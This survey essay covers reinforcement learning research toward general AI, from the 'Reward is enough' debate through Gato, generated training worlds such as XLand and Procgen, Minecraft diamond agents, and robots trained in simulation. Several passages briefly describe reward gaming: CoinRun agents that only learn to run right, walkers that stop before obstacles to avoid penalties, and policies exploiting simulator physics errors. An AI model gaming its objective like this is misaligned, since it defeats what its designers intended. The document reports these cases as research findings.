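In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat called the thesis so vague as to be almost meaningless. He complained that Silver and colleagues gave no specific evidence and kept repeating that observed abilities are consistent with reward maximisation. Almost any ability is useful for something, so it is hard to name an observation that would refute the thesis. One reply, found in course slides at McGill University, is that the paper is a thought experiment about whether the pursuit of reward could serve as a single formulation of the whole problem, rather than an empirical finding. That is a reasonable defence of the first three steps, but it gives no reason to invest in RL. Only the fourth step makes a prediction, and even then a defender can blame any failure on an agent that was too weak or a world that was too simple.

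The fourth step may also fail in practice, because a learner may never find the behaviour that earns the most reward. Silver and colleagues offered no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. They replied that, besides learning from reward, an agent can learn by estimating values, predicting what it will observe next, and watching other agents. This also answers part of the information argument, since an agent that predicts its observations gets many bits of information per step. But it brings their proposal closer to LeCun's, because most of the learning would then come from prediction.

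In *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, Alexander distinguished what is possible in principle from what people can build. If people can't design good enough agents, RL is not a practical route to general AI, whatever reward could achieve in theory. He also proposed designing RL agents as a difficult test. People can do it, so a general AI should be able to as well, and some environment would have to reward it for doing so. Rewarding the AI for every new agent would encourage it to produce bad ones, so the environment would need to measure their quality. And an agent that could design a chess learner should also be able to design an agent that designs chess learners, and so on without end. Alexander concluded that nobody can establish the thesis by considering abilities one at a time, as Silver and colleagues had tried to do.

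The argument depends heavily on the environment. The squirrel lives in a forest full of rivals, and the pebble collector lives in a world with people to persuade and companies to found. Silver and colleagues answered that some form of intelligence would emerge whatever the details of the environment, just as children develop sophisticated abilities in any culture. But every child grows up among people who already talk, teach and use tools. An agent trained in simulation needs someone to build a world that requires those abilities, and neither Go nor Dota 2 requires many of them. *Reward is enough* could therefore be right about the natural world and still give little support to the claim that RL in games is sufficient.

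*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) disputed the assumption that a single number can represent everything an agent should care about. Silver and colleagues had written that a reward can combine several objectives as a weighted sum. Vamplew and colleagues replied that maximizing a weighted sum rules out certain compromises. Suppose a delivery robot has three possible policies. The first scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, the second scores 0 and 10, and the third scores 4 for both. With a weight of w on speed and 1 − w on safety, the totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two totals is always at least 5, so the robot never chooses the balanced policy, even if its owner would prefer it.

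The example is a stronger objection to weighted sums than to single-number rewards. If the robot's reward were the lower of its two scores, the balanced policy would get the highest reward. Vamplew and colleagues had a better argument, which was about changing goals. A robot that receives speed and safety as separate rewards can learn about both and adapt almost at once when its owner starts to care more about safety, whereas a robot that has seen only the total has no basis for adapting. This matters for general AI, which has to handle goals it was not trained on. Vamplew and colleagues also noted that animals have separate drives, such as hunger and pain, which work on different time scales.

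Silver and colleagues had regarded problems with several objectives as special cases of maximising one reward. Vamplew and colleagues thought a single reward was the special case, a list of rewards with one entry. They agreed with Silver and colleagues that a single reward could produce knowledge, imitation and basic language, but disagreed about sophisticated social behaviour, adapting to new tasks, and safety. On safety, they thought an agent with only one number to maximise was more likely to behave dangerously.

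### Gato: game agents and text in one network

In May 2022 a different group at DeepMind tried to combine GPT-3's breadth with the skills of game-playing agents. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna et al., 2022) introduced Gato, a single network that played Atari games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a robot arm. It used the same weights for all 604 of its tasks.

Gato worked like a language model. Reed and colleagues turned pieces of words, patches of images, button presses, and the positions and forces of robot joints into tokens, rounding each joint value to one of 1,024 levels. The network learned to predict the next token when that token was text or an action. To play a game, it received a demonstration of the task and the current screen, and the token it predicted became the next button press.

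Gato's training used no reward. For the simulated tasks, DeepMind had trained specialist agents with RL and recorded their play. Gato learned to imitate the better episodes, so its skills at these tasks still came from RL. Recordings of control tasks, including these, made up about 85% of its training data, and text and images made up the rest. Training took about four days on 256 of Google's chips, but that doesn't include training the specialists.

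On a scale where random play scores 0% and the specialist 100%, Gato exceeded 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. It reached the average human score in 23 of 51 Atari games. A network of the same size trained only on Atari did so in 44, so training on many kinds of task made Gato worse at Atari. This may have been because Gato was small. It had 1.2 billion weights, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's, because Reed and colleagues wanted it to be fast enough to control a robot. Performance improved with size across the three sizes they tried.

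DeepMind also tested transfer directly by leaving four tasks out of the training data, then training a smaller version of Gato on a few demonstrations of each.

| New task | Effect of earlier training |
|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | helped most when it included all the data; text and images alone did not help |
| Assembling parts with a simulated robot arm | helped most when it included all the data; text and images alone made results worse |
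| Collecting apples in a 3D maze | similar tasks were already enough; text and images alone also helped |
| Boxing on Atari | no benefit; an untrained network did better |

Gato's skills transferred between tasks that looked alike, but not to an Atari game whose screen looked unlike the rest of the data. The most encouraging result came from the robot arm. In Gato's original training data, the arm only stacked red blocks on blue ones. After training on 500 human demonstrations of stacking blue on green, and some simulated ones, Gato succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch on the new task.

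Gato did not match GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from a prompt. Its context held only 1,024 tokens, and a single image could take up more than a hundred, so often only a few moments of a demonstration fit. In early tests on new environments, demonstrations in the prompt made no significant difference to its performance. Its conversation was often superficial or wrong. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), an outside review, judged that Gato did not yet fully benefit from sharing one network across tasks, though larger versions might.

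Reed and colleagues also noted that there was no collection of recorded actions comparable in size to the web text available for training GPT-3. Later researchers partly got around this by starting with a model already trained on text and images. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes one such agent, which could play video games, operate software and control simulated robots. It succeeded 83% of the time at picking up objects in simulated homes it had not seen before, outperforming a policy trained by RL with access to the simulator's exact internal state. When trained by imitation alone, however, the agent rarely coped well with its own mistakes.

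## Many generated worlds, and Minecraft, 2019–2025

Agents that learn by trial and error tend to memorise the levels they train on. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that has mastered ten levels of a video game often fails badly on the eleventh. Gato learned its wide range of tasks by imitating recordings from many specialists. Other researchers kept trial and error but used software to generate so many levels or games that memorising them would be useless. OpenAI had already tried variety in training with Universe, but generated worlds let researchers measure the effect of that variety.

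### How many levels it takes to stop memorising

Cobbe and colleagues built a simple game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left edge of a level and must get past pits, saws and monsters to reach a coin at the right edge. A program generates the levels, so their number is unlimited. They trained agents with PPO for 256 million steps on sets of levels that varied in size, then tested them on new levels from the same generator without further learning. The table gives the percentage of levels the agents solved. The smaller network has the design DeepMind had used for DQN.

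| Training levels | Smaller network, training levels | Smaller network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

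With 100 training levels, both networks did about 33 points worse on new levels than on familiar ones. The larger network almost closed this gap with 4,000 levels. The amount of variety needed depends on the game. In randomly generated mazes, where the agent sees only its surroundings and has to remember where it has been, the gap was still 12 points after training on 16,000 mazes and disappeared at about 128,000.

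In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right edge, so an agent that has learned to run right scores as well as one that has learned to look for coins. Success on new levels therefore shows that a skill carries over to new layouts, but not that the agent has learned the goal its designers intended.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the experiment to 16 games, which make up the Procgen benchmark. Agents needed up to 10,000 levels of a game to do as well on new levels as on familiar ones. In many of the games, adding levels beyond a certain point also raised the score on the training levels. The researchers' explanation is that easy levels teach skills that help with hard ones. When they restricted training to a single difficult level in eight of the games, agents earned no reward in 200 million steps. Variety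 therefore helps agents explore, as well as reducing memorisation.

Their most worrying result came from an experiment that imitated the usual way of training on Atari games. The agent played the same levels in the same order every time and went back to the first whenever it failed. It became competent at the first several levels of most games, but when the researchers shuffled the levels, they found it had learned almost nothing general about the game. An Atari agent also sees nearly identical screens repeatedly, so some of the famous Atari scores may have come from memorised routes.

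These experiments suggest that agents memorise because their training has too little variety, rather than because of a fixed limit of RL. But each agent learned only one game, and needed thousands of examples of that game to handle a new example of it.

### POET's home-made obstacle courses

Generating tasks at random wastes a lot of practice. An agent learns little from a task it always solves and nothing from one where it never earns a reward. Several groups therefore tried to generate tasks at the edge of the agent's ability.

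Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), at Uber, proposed one such method with general AI in mind in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*. They argued that no amount of competition at a fixed task such as Go would produce an AI that can write poetry or invent mathematics. They said the tasks have to change too, and nobody knows which sequence of tasks leads from present programs to general ability. They took evolution as their model because it produced both problems, such as leaves high up in trees, and solutions, such as giraffes.

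Their test was much more modest. A simulated two-legged walker had to cross a flat, side-on landscape with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. POET maintains up to 20 obstacle courses, each paired with its own neural network. It starts with level ground and a random network, then repeats three steps:

1. It makes random changes to courses on which the walkers do well. It keeps a new course only if a walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, where 230 counts as solving a course, and it gives priority to the most unusual ones.
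2. It trains each network on its own course. The method is a relative of RL that tries many small random changes to the weights and moves towards those that scored well.
3. It tries each network on the other courses. If a visitor does better than the resident network, or would after a little training, it takes the resident's place.

Wang and colleagues then trained new networks directly on five of the courses POET had invented and solved, with five attempts at each. The best score on any course was 39.6. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle because the penalty for falling was 100 points. A simple curriculum, which made one course gradually harder until it matched the target, often worked for the easier targets but failed on the harder ones with the same amount of computation.

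Without the third step, POET solved none of the courses in the most difficult category. In one run, a walker on level ground learned to shuffle in a crouch. A copy of it moved to a course with stumps, where it had to learn to stand up and jump. POET later copied the upright walker back to the level ground, where it eventually scored 349. The crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training. A human designer probably wouldn't have used stumps to teach walking on flat ground.

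The comparison favours POET to some extent, because the targets were courses it had already solved, and it cannot be directed to master a course chosen in advance. POET is evidence that a varied set of tasks helps to find difficult skills, but each network specialised in its own course, and POET did not combine the skills in one agent. A follow-up, *Enhanced POET* (2020), noted that the original still had difficulty balancing the invention of new challenges with mastering them.

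### Regret as a measure of useful difficulty

POET's limits of 50 and 300 were hand-picked. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) replaced such limits with a quantity called regret in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. Regret is the difference between the best possible return in an environment and the return the agent actually gets. Since the best possible return is usually unknown, their method, PAIRED, trains a second agent and uses its return instead:

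regret(θ) = U(second agent, θ) − U(main agent, θ)

Here θ stands for the environment's settings, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and U is the return. A third network chooses θ and receives the regret as its reward. The main agent learns to reduce the regret, and the second agent learns to increase it. Suppose reaching the goal quickly is worth almost 1 and failing is worth 0.

| Maze | Second agent | Main agent | Regret |
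|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Winding path | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The designer network gets no reward for an impossible maze or a trivial one, so it learns to build mazes that one agent can solve and the other can't yet. Once the main agent learns to solve a maze, the regret there falls, and the designer must build a harder one to be rewarded. The two older approaches don't raise the difficulty this way, because placing walls at random rarely produces anything like a maze, and a designer rewarded for the agent's failure walls off the goal. Dennis and colleagues found that agents trained with PAIRED did better on unfamiliar mazes than agents trained with either older approach. They also proved that, if some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, an agent that minimises its worst-case regret will find such a policy. The proof assumes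 that success and failure are clearly distinct and that training reaches the optimum.

In practice, the second agent is an imperfect stand-in for the best possible agent. If neither agent can solve a maze, the maze's estimated regret is zero, even if a better agent could solve it. Chance can also inflate the estimate, because PAIRED compares the second agent's best run with the main agent's average. If both agents succeed half the time, the estimate is close to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, although they are equally good.

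Opponents complicate the choice of tasks further. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes a method called MAESTRO that chooses the level and the opponent together. Choosing them separately can miss the best practice. For example, an agent's regret might be 0.5 against opponent A on both of two levels, but 0.9 against opponent B on the first level and 0 on the second. Choosing the opponent and the level with the highest average regret would pair A with the first level, where regret is only 0.5, although B on that level would be better practice. Samvelyan tested MAESTRO on laser tag and on car racing, where the tests included models of Formula 1 tracks. Samvelyan also used regret to find arrangements of the players and the ball that a strong football program handled badly.

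### XLand

DeepMind applied these ideas on a much larger scale in XLand, a generated 3D world for up to three players, described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021). An XLand task combines a landscape of blocks and ramps, a goal for each player, and the policies of the other players. Goals are combinations of simple conditions. For example, a player might have to either hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or stand near the yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who isn't holding it. Play lasts 900 time steps, or two minutes at normal speed, and a player earns 1 point for each step at which its goal is satisfied. The agent sees an image of the world and its own goal, but not its score or the other players' goals.

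Before using a task, the training program runs the agent and a random player on it ten times each. It rejects the task if the agent already does well, if the agent is not reliably better than the random player, or if the random player does well enough. The program sets separate thresholds for each agent and adjusts them during training. One possible setting excludes any task on which the agent scores more than 450 in any of the ten runs. In one comparison, performance dropped by about 65% when the researchers used unfiltered tasks. Training proceeded in five generations, and each new generation began by imitating the best agent from the previous one.

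According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the last generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks in XLand, which combined about 700,000 games with 4,000 landscapes. At XLand's normal speed, 200 billion steps is about 850 years of play.

The final agent earned some reward on 95% of the new test tasks. Stooke and colleagues examined the rest and found that they were impossible even for people. For instance, some required an opponent to pick up an object, which a player cannot force. The main result is that the agent succeeded on every solvable task, but the standard for success is low, because a single point out of 900 is enough.

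In a better test, the trained agent and an untrained one each practised some hand-made tasks for 100 million steps, or about 30 minutes of computing.

| Agent | Average score, as a share of the 900-point maximum |
|---|---|
| Untrained, after practice | 9% |
| XLand agent, before practice | 39% |
| XLand agent, after practice | 77% |

On most of these tasks, the untrained agent earned no reward. This is clear evidence of transfer, and earlier game agents had produced hardly any. Part of the trained agent's advantage must come from basics such as steering and recognising objects, which the untrained agent had to learn in the same half hour.

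The agents also did things nobody had taught them. In one task, the target stood on a high platform with no ramp, which could not happen in training. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the platform, froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. DeepMind acknowledged that such behaviour often looked accidental, though it occurred consistently. Trying things until something works is useful in many tasks, but it fails when a task needs several correct steps in a row. The agent failed at tasks that required more than one ramp. It also walked into chasms and stayed there, because it could escape from every place in its training worlds.

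### How narrow XLand was

Stooke and colleagues calculated that XLand allows more than 10¹⁸ goals and 10³⁷ two-player games, all built by combining a short list of parts. The objects have four shapes and three colours, and each condition in a goal is about being near, being on, seeing or holding something. Every task has the same controls and physics. Hide and seek counted as a new game, but the agent had often trained with the goal of seeing another player. The tests therefore measured whether the agent could recombine familiar parts, and none tested it outside XLand.

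DeepMind's next version of XLand made the physics less predictable. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) introduced it along with the Adaptive Agent, or AdA. The new XLand has "production rules", which change objects under certain conditions. A rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple pyramid when they touch. If the rule is hidden, the agent has to discover it by experiment. AdA gets several attempts at each task and keeps its memory when the world resets between them, so it can use the first attempt to explore and later ones to apply what it has found.

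AdA's weights stay fixed during these attempts, and the trial and error takes place in its memory, much as GPT-3 picks up a task from examples in its prompt. DeepMind drew on a pool of up to 25 billion generated tasks and found that AdA adapted to new ones about as quickly as people did. Performance improved with larger networks, longer memories and a richer set of training tasks. The last result is the most relevant to general AI, because it means transfer grew with the variety of training tasks. But the new tasks were still XLand tasks, with the same few kinds of object and the same controls.

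### Kinetix and games written by language models

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024), from the University of Oxford, tested the same idea in two dimensions. It generated tens of millions of small physics puzzles out of circles, polygons, motors and thrusters. The aim of every puzzle is to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. Depending on the parts, this can mean driving a car, landing a rocket or controlling a robot arm.

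To select puzzles, they used a simpler measure than regret. If the agent solves a puzzle with probability p, its usefulness for training is

p × (1 − p)

The agent's success rate multiplied by its failure rate is largest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. The product falls to 0.09 at success rates of 10% and 90%, and to zero for puzzles that the agent always or never solves. Using this measure also avoids the need for a second agent.

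The trained agent solved some hand-made puzzles at the first attempt. With extra practice on a particular puzzle, it did much better than agents trained from scratch, and it solved some that they failed completely. Kinetix repeated XLand's main finding in a different world and with much less computing. It has the same limitation, since all its puzzles share the same parts and a single aim.

Language models have since made it easier to vary the games themselves. Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out in *PlayTrain* that researchers had mostly varied layouts and random seeds, because each new kind of game took so much programming, and that this is too limited for testing broad generalisation. In their system, a language model can write a complete game from a short description and change its rules in response to another prompt. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to copy 24 Atari and Procgen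 games and to make variants, such as a Flappy Bird in which the bird has to drop through a hoop.

Training on their games is also fast. With PPO and the network recommended for Procgen, 200 million steps take about 50 minutes on a machine with four graphics processors. That is 3.3 processor-hours, compared with 24 for the original Procgen, though newer processors account for some of the difference. PlayTrain therefore reduces the computing time needed to test whether practice on thousands of really different games carries over to new ones. These experiments do not answer that question, because each agent learned a single game. DeepMind has pursued a similar aim with Genie, a model that generates playable worlds in which its SIMA 2 agent can practise.

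### The Minecraft diamond

Minecraft allows a different comparison because researchers have tried several methods on the same task in it. The game generates a new landscape for each world, so memorising a route doesn't help. To get a diamond, a player has to cut wood, make a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, mine stone for a better pickaxe and a furnace, smelt iron for an iron pickaxe, and then find a diamond deep underground. Each step depends on the earlier ones. An agent rewarded only for the diamond would almost certainly never find one by chance, so the RL projects also rewarded the items along the way.

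OpenAI started with human play. For *Video PreTraining* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022), it paid people to play Minecraft for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements. A network learned from these recordings to infer a player's actions from video, which is easier than predicting them because the network can use later frames. It then labelled 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet with the actions it inferred. A second network, VPT, learned from those labelled videos to predict the player's next action, much as GPT-3 predicts the next token.

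Imitation alone produced an agent that could gather wood and make a crafting table. OpenAI trained it further on recordings of the early game, then used RL to reward it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The RL stage penalised the agent for moving too far from the pretrained policy, as AlphaStar's training had. After about 1.4 million ten-minute episodes, or 27 years of play, the agent found diamonds in about 20% of episodes. It made a diamond pickaxe, which takes three diamonds, in 2.5%. Skilled players need more than 20 minutes to make one.

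The control run used the same RL training but started from random weights. It earned almost no reward and never even learned to collect wood reliably.

A Minecraft agent that acts at random will almost never break a tree trunk. VPT makes 20 decisions per second, and breaking a trunk by hand takes about three seconds, so the agent has to choose to hold down the mouse button about 60 times in a row while looking at the same block. If it presses at random half the time, the chance of doing so is 1 in 2⁶⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁸. Even an agent that presses 90% of the time succeeds in only about one attempt in 550. Every human recording contains this behaviour, so an agent can learn it by imitation instead of having to find it by chance.

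### DreamerV3, Voyager and Dreamer 4

A year later, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, which found diamonds without human recordings. Like MuZero, it learns a world model from its own play. It trains its policy on short sequences generated by the model, whereas MuZero searches through possible moves before each action. This lets it practise many times on each piece of real experience. The agent then plays with the improved policy, and the new recordings are used to improve the model.

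Every DreamerV3 agent found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play, while none of the older RL methods tested under the same conditions found any. At the end of training, however, the agents got a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes. DreamerV3 also worked on more than 150 other tasks with the same settings, from Atari games to simulated robots, though each task needed its own training run.

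The researchers had also made Minecraft easier to explore. Blocks broke much faster, so the agent didn't have to hold down a button for seconds. It could craft an item with a single action instead of moving a mouse through menus, and it received a list of its possessions as well as the image. These changes removed the kind of obstacle that had caused OpenAI's control run to fail.

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used no RL. It connected GPT-4 to Minecraft through a programming library that already had commands for finding a path or mining a block. GPT-4 received a text description of its surroundings, proposed a task for itself and wrote a program to carry it out. It then corrected the program using error messages and feedback from the game. Voyager stored each program that worked and could reuse it in later programs. GPT-4's weights never changed, so everything Voyager learned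 was in the stored programs.

Voyager made a diamond tool in one of three runs, after 102 rounds of writing and correcting code. In a later test, it started in a new world with no items but kept its stored programs. It made a diamond pickaxe in all three attempts, after about 19 rounds on average. Game-trained agents usually lack this ability to reuse skills, which Voyager had because its skills were readable programs that GPT-4 could combine.

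Dreamer 4 went furthest in replacing practice in the game with recordings. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a world model on about 2,500 hours of the recorded play that OpenAI had paid for. They then taught a policy to imitate the players and improved it by RL inside the world model. The agent did not play the real game until its final test, where it made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long episodes and found a diamond in 0.7%.

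| Method | Human data | Practice in the real game | Result | Interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT with RL | 2,000 hours with recorded actions and 70,000 hours of web video | 27 years | diamond in about 20% of 10-minute episodes | image, mouse and keyboard |
| VPT's control run | none | same RL training | no reliable collection of wood | image, mouse and keyboard |
| DreamerV3 | none | 58 days | diamond in 0.4% of 30-minute episodes; every agent found at least one | image and list of possessions, simplified actions, faster mining |
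| Voyager | GPT-4's training text and a hand-written command library | up to 160 rounds of code | diamond tool in 1 of 3 runs | text description and program code |
| Dreamer 4 | about 2,500 hours with recorded actions | none | diamond in 0.7% of 60-minute episodes | image, mouse and keyboard |

The success rates come from different tests, so they don't form a ranking. DreamerV3 had three times as long as VPT for each attempt, and Dreamer 4 had six times as long. Voyager's result counts whole runs, in which it could keep trying, and is for making a diamond tool, which takes more than finding one diamond. The interfaces differ even more. Voyager could make its character walk somewhere with one line of code, while VPT needed hundreds of small movements. DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 have similar rates, but DreamerV3 played an easier version of the game and Dreamer 4 had never practised in the real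 one.

### What human data was worth

The comparison with the control run is the most informative because the two agents had the same game, controls and rewards. The agent trained with human data reached diamonds through RL, while the one without it did not get past the first step, cutting wood. This doesn't prove that human data is indispensable, because the control used only one algorithm, and a method that explores better might have learned to cut wood eventually.

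DreamerV3 supports that doubt, since it found diamonds with no recordings and less than 1% of the practice in VPT's RL stage. But people still helped it by simplifying the controls and choosing which items to reward. Human knowledge can enter through recordings, text, rewards or the design of the interface, and it is easy to assume that a method without one of these uses none of them. No method in the table learned to find diamonds with the ordinary controls and without human data.

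VPT and Dreamer 4 also used recordings differently. In VPT, recordings mainly solved the problem of exploration, and the agent still needed decades of practice to become good. In Dreamer 4, they replaced the game itself, because the world model learned from them how Minecraft responds to a player's actions. Dreamer 4's approach is more promising for tasks outside games, where practice can be slow or dangerous and nobody has written a simulator. But the resulting agent was unreliable, and obtained a diamond in fewer than one episode out of a hundred.

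In both projects, RL improved on imitation alone. VPT could make a crafting table before RL and a diamond pickaxe after it, and practising inside its world model made Dreamer 4 better than the policy that only copied people. The Minecraft results therefore support using human data until rewards become frequent enough to learn from, then using RL to improve further. They provide little evidence about whether these skills would be useful outside Minecraft, because the researchers tested them only there.

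## Robots trained in simulation, 2017–2026

Robots are the most direct test of whether skill learned in simulation is useful outside it. A robot that practises in a simulator has to work in the physical world, which the simulator only approximates, whereas a Minecraft agent only has to play well in Minecraft.

### The gap between simulator and reality

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish two gaps. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and the real environment, both in how things move and in what the robot's sensors report. The performance gap is the difference in how well one policy π does in the two:

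performance gap = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

Here J is the average return. Engineers can't eliminate the reality gap, because nobody can compute every detail of friction, turbulence and sensor noise, but they can make the performance gap small if the policy works despite the differences between simulation and reality.

The reality gap has many causes. Simulators usually treat a robot's parts as perfectly rigid, though real ones bend and vibrate. Real motors lose strength as the battery drains, and joints wear out. Friction is hard to measure and changes from floor to floor. RL can add to the problem, since the agent may learn a movement that earns reward only because of an error in the simulated physics.

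### Domain randomisation

From about 2017, robotics researchers dealt with this by making the simulator deliberately inconsistent. The method is called domain randomisation:

1. The researchers list the properties that the simulator may have wrong, such as friction, mass, the delay between a command and the movement, and the colours and lighting in camera images.
2. They choose a range for each property.
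3. At the start of each practice attempt, the program draws a random value for every property from its range.
4. The agent trains on all these attempts without being told the values.
5. The researchers run the finished policy on the real robot.

Training maximises the average of J over simulators with different settings λ, instead of J in a single simulator. If the ranges of these settings are wide enough, the real world is like one more variation of the simulator for the policy.

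Varying the friction in simulation changes how a robot learns to walk. A foot slips when the tangent of the angle between its push and the vertical exceeds the coefficient of friction. If the simulated ground always has a coefficient of 1, a robot can learn to push at 40°, but on a real floor with a coefficient of 0.7 it will slip at anything above 35°. A robot trained on coefficients from 0.5 to 1.25 has fallen often enough to keep its pushes below about 27°, so it will stay upright on the real floor, though it may walk more cautiously than it needs to.

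A policy with a memory can avoid some of this caution by working out during the attempt what kind of world it is in.

### The Rubik's Cube hand

OpenAI's best-known robotics project relied on varying the simulator's physical properties during training. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a five-fingered hand with PPO, entirely in simulation, and used a program to set the range for each property. Training began with a single setting based on measurements of the real hand. From time to time the program fixed one property at the edge of its range and tested the policy there. It widened the range a little if the policy did well and narrowed it if the policy did badly. By the end, the simulated cube could measure anything from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres, and gravity could be between about 60% and 140% of its real strength.

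The team measured the effect on an easier task, turning a plain block to one requested position after another. The table gives the average number of positions reached in a row, up to 50.

| Choice of ranges | In simulation | On the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two policies performed about equally well in simulation, so nobody could have predicted from those results which would work better on the physical hand. The figures for the physical hand come from only ten attempts per policy, but the difference is large.

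Randomisation mattered even more for vision. A separate network estimated the cube's position and orientation from camera images. When the team trained it on images without random variation, its orientation estimate was off by 4° in simulation and 129° in reality, which is no better than guessing. With variation, the errors were 6.5° in simulation and 7.8° in reality.

The Rubik's Cube policy trained for about 13,000 simulated years over several months. An ordinary program, the Kociemba solver, worked out the sequence of moves, and the policy only had to carry them out with a robot hand. How often it succeeded depended on the number of moves and on how the system tracked the cube's faces.

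| Training and sensing | 15 face rotations | 26 face rotations |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand, sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges for months, sensors inside the cube | 60% | 20% |
| The same policy, faces tracked by camera | 20% | 0% |

The 20% success rate, two successes in ten attempts, is for close to the worst case, since almost any scrambled cube needs fewer than 26 rotations. The full sequence had 43 steps, including the flips that bring a new face to the top. If every step were equally likely to succeed, a 20% success rate would mean that each one worked about 96% of the time. Solving nine cubes out of ten would require 99.8% per step. Short demonstrations therefore don't show whether a robot hand is reliable enough for long tasks.

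The hand used its memory to adapt to its circumstances, as the AdA agent did in XLand. In simulated tests, the first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones. When Akkaya and colleagues erased the memory halfway through an attempt, the flips slowed down and then sped up again. The real hand also kept turning the cube when the researchers put a rubber glove on it or prodded the cube with a toy giraffe, neither of which had occurred in training. The hand's skill therefore transferred to new physical conditions, though still within one task.

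### Legged walking

OpenAI closed its robotics team a year later, but other groups made the approach routine for walking robots. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) simulated thousands of four-legged robots at once on a single graphics processor. Training took less than four minutes for flat ground and 20 minutes for slopes, stairs and obstacles. Earlier controllers that sensed the terrain ahead had taken 82 to 120 hours to train.

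Each simulated robot started on easy ground and moved to a harder level when it walked off its patch. The program varied the friction, added noise to the sensor readings, and pushed the robots every ten seconds. The reward had nine terms, the main ones for walking at the commanded speed and others penalising collisions and jerky movements. Real motors were too complicated to simulate from first principles, so the team used a neural network to imitate them. The policies then worked on the real robot.

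*Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) addressed the problem of unreliable vision. Snow can cause errors in depth sensor readings, and tall grass registers as solid. The researchers first used RL to train a "teacher" policy that had access to the exact shape of the simulated ground. A "student" policy then learned to copy the teacher's actions from noisy and incomplete readings, so it had to learn when to rely on its depth sensors and when to rely on the feel of the ground.

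Researchers put a controller trained in simulation on a robot called ANYmal, without any further training, and took it on a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike in Switzerland. The robot finished in 78 minutes, compared with the 76 suggested by a hiking planner, and never fell. The team stopped it only to change batteries and refit a shoe. Training had never included this mountain, so the hike is much stronger evidence than a laboratory test that skills learned in simulation transfer to the real world.

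Later work has added speed and variety. In *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026), one policy takes a robot over stairs, hurdles, stepping stones and fallen branches, with peaks of 6 metres per second when it drops from a height. The standard method for humanoid robots is now to train them with RL to follow reference movements, according to *ω-0* (2026). Some of these projects use very large collections of recorded motion, which supply much of the style and range of movement, while RL teaches the robot to keep its balance.

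A robot can learn to walk without simulation. Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, trained a real four-legged robot from experience on grass, mulch and a hiking trail, and it learned to walk in 20 minutes on each. They used a carefully tuned motor controller, and walking is easier than climbing over obstacles. But their result weakens the common assumption that RL always needs more experience than a physical robot can gather.

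### Drone racing

Drones were the first robots to beat human champions at a physical sport. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues raced their drone, Swift, against three champions on a 75-metre course with seven gates. Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time by half a second.

To narrow the reality gap, the researchers trained a policy in simulation, flew it on the real course, and recorded where the drone's movements and position estimates differed from the simulator's predictions. They then added models of those differences to the simulator and continued training there. This method needs less guesswork than domain randomisation, but the resulting policy is specific to one drone and one course.

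Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for expert pilots, and its motion sensor gave it information the pilots didn't have, but the pilots' cameras delivered four times as many images per second. Swift couldn't recover from a crash, a change in lighting could make it fail, and it took no account of its opponent. Four of its ten defeats were due to collisions with the other drone and four to hitting a gate.

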